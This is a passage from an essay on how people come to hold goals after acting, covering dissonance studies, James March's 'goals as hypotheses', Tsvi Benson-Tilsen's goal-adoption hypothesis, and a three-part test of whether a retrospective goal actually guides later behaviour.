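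Vaidis and colleagues consider self-perception as an explanation for the shift that did occur, but think the writers' discomfort counts against it, since Bem's theory has no place for discomfort. This argument is not very strong, because discomfort may have accompanied the change without causing it. Among those who had freely argued for the proposal, the more uncomfortable ones ended up less favourable to it. The result for choice is a bigger problem for Bem. His theory also predicts a smaller shift among people who were instructed to write the essay, since an observer should learn less about their views from it.

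The simplest explanation is probably that students who spent several minutes thinking of arguments found some of them persuasive, although the experiment cannot show whether this is right. The finding that arguing for a position can shift a person's attitude slightly toward it has held up. Even after the shift, the average student who had argued for the proposal still firmly opposed it, rating it about 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 9.

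### Goals as hypotheses

Acting can change what people want, and James March, who studied how organisations make decisions, thought they should use this deliberately. In his 1971 essay "The Technology of Foolishness", he complained that under theories of rational choice, people can doubt almost everything except their goals, which are often what they are least sure of. He recommended treating goals as hypotheses. A person would act on a goal provisionally, sometimes playfully and without a good reason, and use the experience to decide whether to keep it.

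Someone who is unsure whether she wants to teach can take a class for a term and find out. This differs from choosing a goal afterwards to fit what she did, because the experience can count against the goal. If she dreads every lesson, she has learned that teaching is not for her. But acting on a goal can also change the person testing it. After ten years in the classroom, she may value teaching because she has given it ten years, and then it is hard to say whether she discovered the goal or created it. March's proposal that people test goals by acting on them is advice, not a finding about how people usually get their goals, and it applies to someone who already has a tentative goal before she acts.

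Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, claims that people often adopt goals they have read into their own past behaviour. The process starts from inborn tendencies such as hunger, pain and an interest in faces. It then repeats, because each goal a person adopts shapes the behaviour she later interprets. This could explain how evolution gave people complicated values without encoding them in the genes.

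One of his examples is the finding that people are more likely to agree to a large request after agreeing to a small one. In Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser's 1966 experiment, 76 per cent of householders who had accepted a small sign about safe driving later agreed to have a huge, ugly one on the lawn, compared with 17 per cent of those who had received no earlier request. Perhaps the first group had concluded that road safety mattered to them. Later reviews found a much smaller effect on average. Benson-Tilsen adds that good deeds sometimes have the opposite effect, by making people feel entitled to behave worse.

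Benson-Tilsen admits that the hypothesis's main weakness is that it can explain almost anything. Infants pay special attention to snakes, and a child might later interpret this as a sign that snakes are dangerous, but she could equally conclude that they are good to eat. Infants also pay special attention to faces without growing up to fear them. He quotes a colleague's remark that "interpretation needs a criterion". A person's past behaviour fits many goals, so selecting one of them requires another standard of correction.

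In the comments, one reader suggested courtship as behaviour that the hypothesis could not explain, because it is complicated and directed at a goal even the first time, when there is no earlier courtship to interpret. Benson-Tilsen replied that simpler tendencies, such as enjoying someone's company and seeking more of it, might build up a picture of the goal. The reader thought that people could simply be copying others. Another reader objected that people try to make sense of everything, and that describing all of this as adopting goals is contrived.

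The hypothesis predicts that people who only pretend to hold a value in order to impress others should tend to drop it when nobody is watching, while people who have adopted it as a goal should carry on.

### When an after-the-fact goal is more than a story

That prediction suggests a general test. We can't decide whether an after-the-fact goal is real by asking how well it fits the act that inspired it, because somebody chose it to fit. We have to look at what the agent does next. The goal is more than a story if it passes three checks:

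1. **It predicts.** Later behaviour tends toward the goal more than it would have by chance.
2. **It corrects.** When something gets in the way, the agent adjusts or tries another method.
3. **It guides.** If the agent had adopted a different goal, its later behaviour would have been different.

Correctly predicting that the marksman's later shots will hit the painted square doesn't show that he is aiming at it, because a rifle clamped in a vice would hit it too. A nudge to the barrel would throw off every later shot from the clamped rifle, whereas a marksman who was aiming would bring the barrel back. Even that correction wouldn't show that he was aiming at the painted square, because he might have been aiming at a knot in the wood. To rule that out, we could paint the target on a different square and see whether his shots moved to it.

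In everyday life, too, being able to predict an action does not always show that the person has it as a goal. A woman may notice that she bites her nails whenever she reads and predict quite accurately that she will do it again. But if she puts on gloves and is glad that they stop her, she has not adopted nail-biting as a goal.

The patient who said he was going to get a Coke invented that goal to explain why he had got up, but it could still have guided what he did next. If he went to the fridge, found no Coke and looked in the cupboard, the goal was guiding him by then, even though it had not got him out of his chair. If he wandered past the kitchen and sat down again, the goal never guided him.

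Most of the human studies did not test whether a goal assigned after an act guides later behaviour. Vaidis and colleagues measured attitudes straight after the essay, but not whether the students would act on tuition fees. The political study followed opinions for a week, which suggests that an invented position can persist, but it did not make it harder for anyone to act on those opinions. Freedman and Fraser observed a later act but could only infer that a new goal caused it. A better experiment would swap people's choices between two charities, then make it slightly difficult to donate. If people went to extra trouble for the charity they had originally rejected, the false choice would have given them a real goal.

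### The first act

Passing the test does not make the original act purposed, because later events cannot create an intention that was missing at the time. For example, the patient may drink his Coke as if he had wanted it, even though he did not stand up to get it.

Later events can make new descriptions of an act true, which makes it easy to read a goal back into the act. The philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out in 1965 that historians can say the Thirty Years War began in 1618, though nobody could have known this in 1618. Similarly, an infant's first kick while tethered to a mobile can become the start of her learning to turn it. That describes the kick's place in a longer series of events, not what she had in mind when she kicked.

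A person can even form a goal partway through what looks like a single act. Someone doodling loops may notice that they resemble curly hair and add a face underneath. She draws the face to finish a picture in which the loops are hair, although she did not draw the loops for that purpose.
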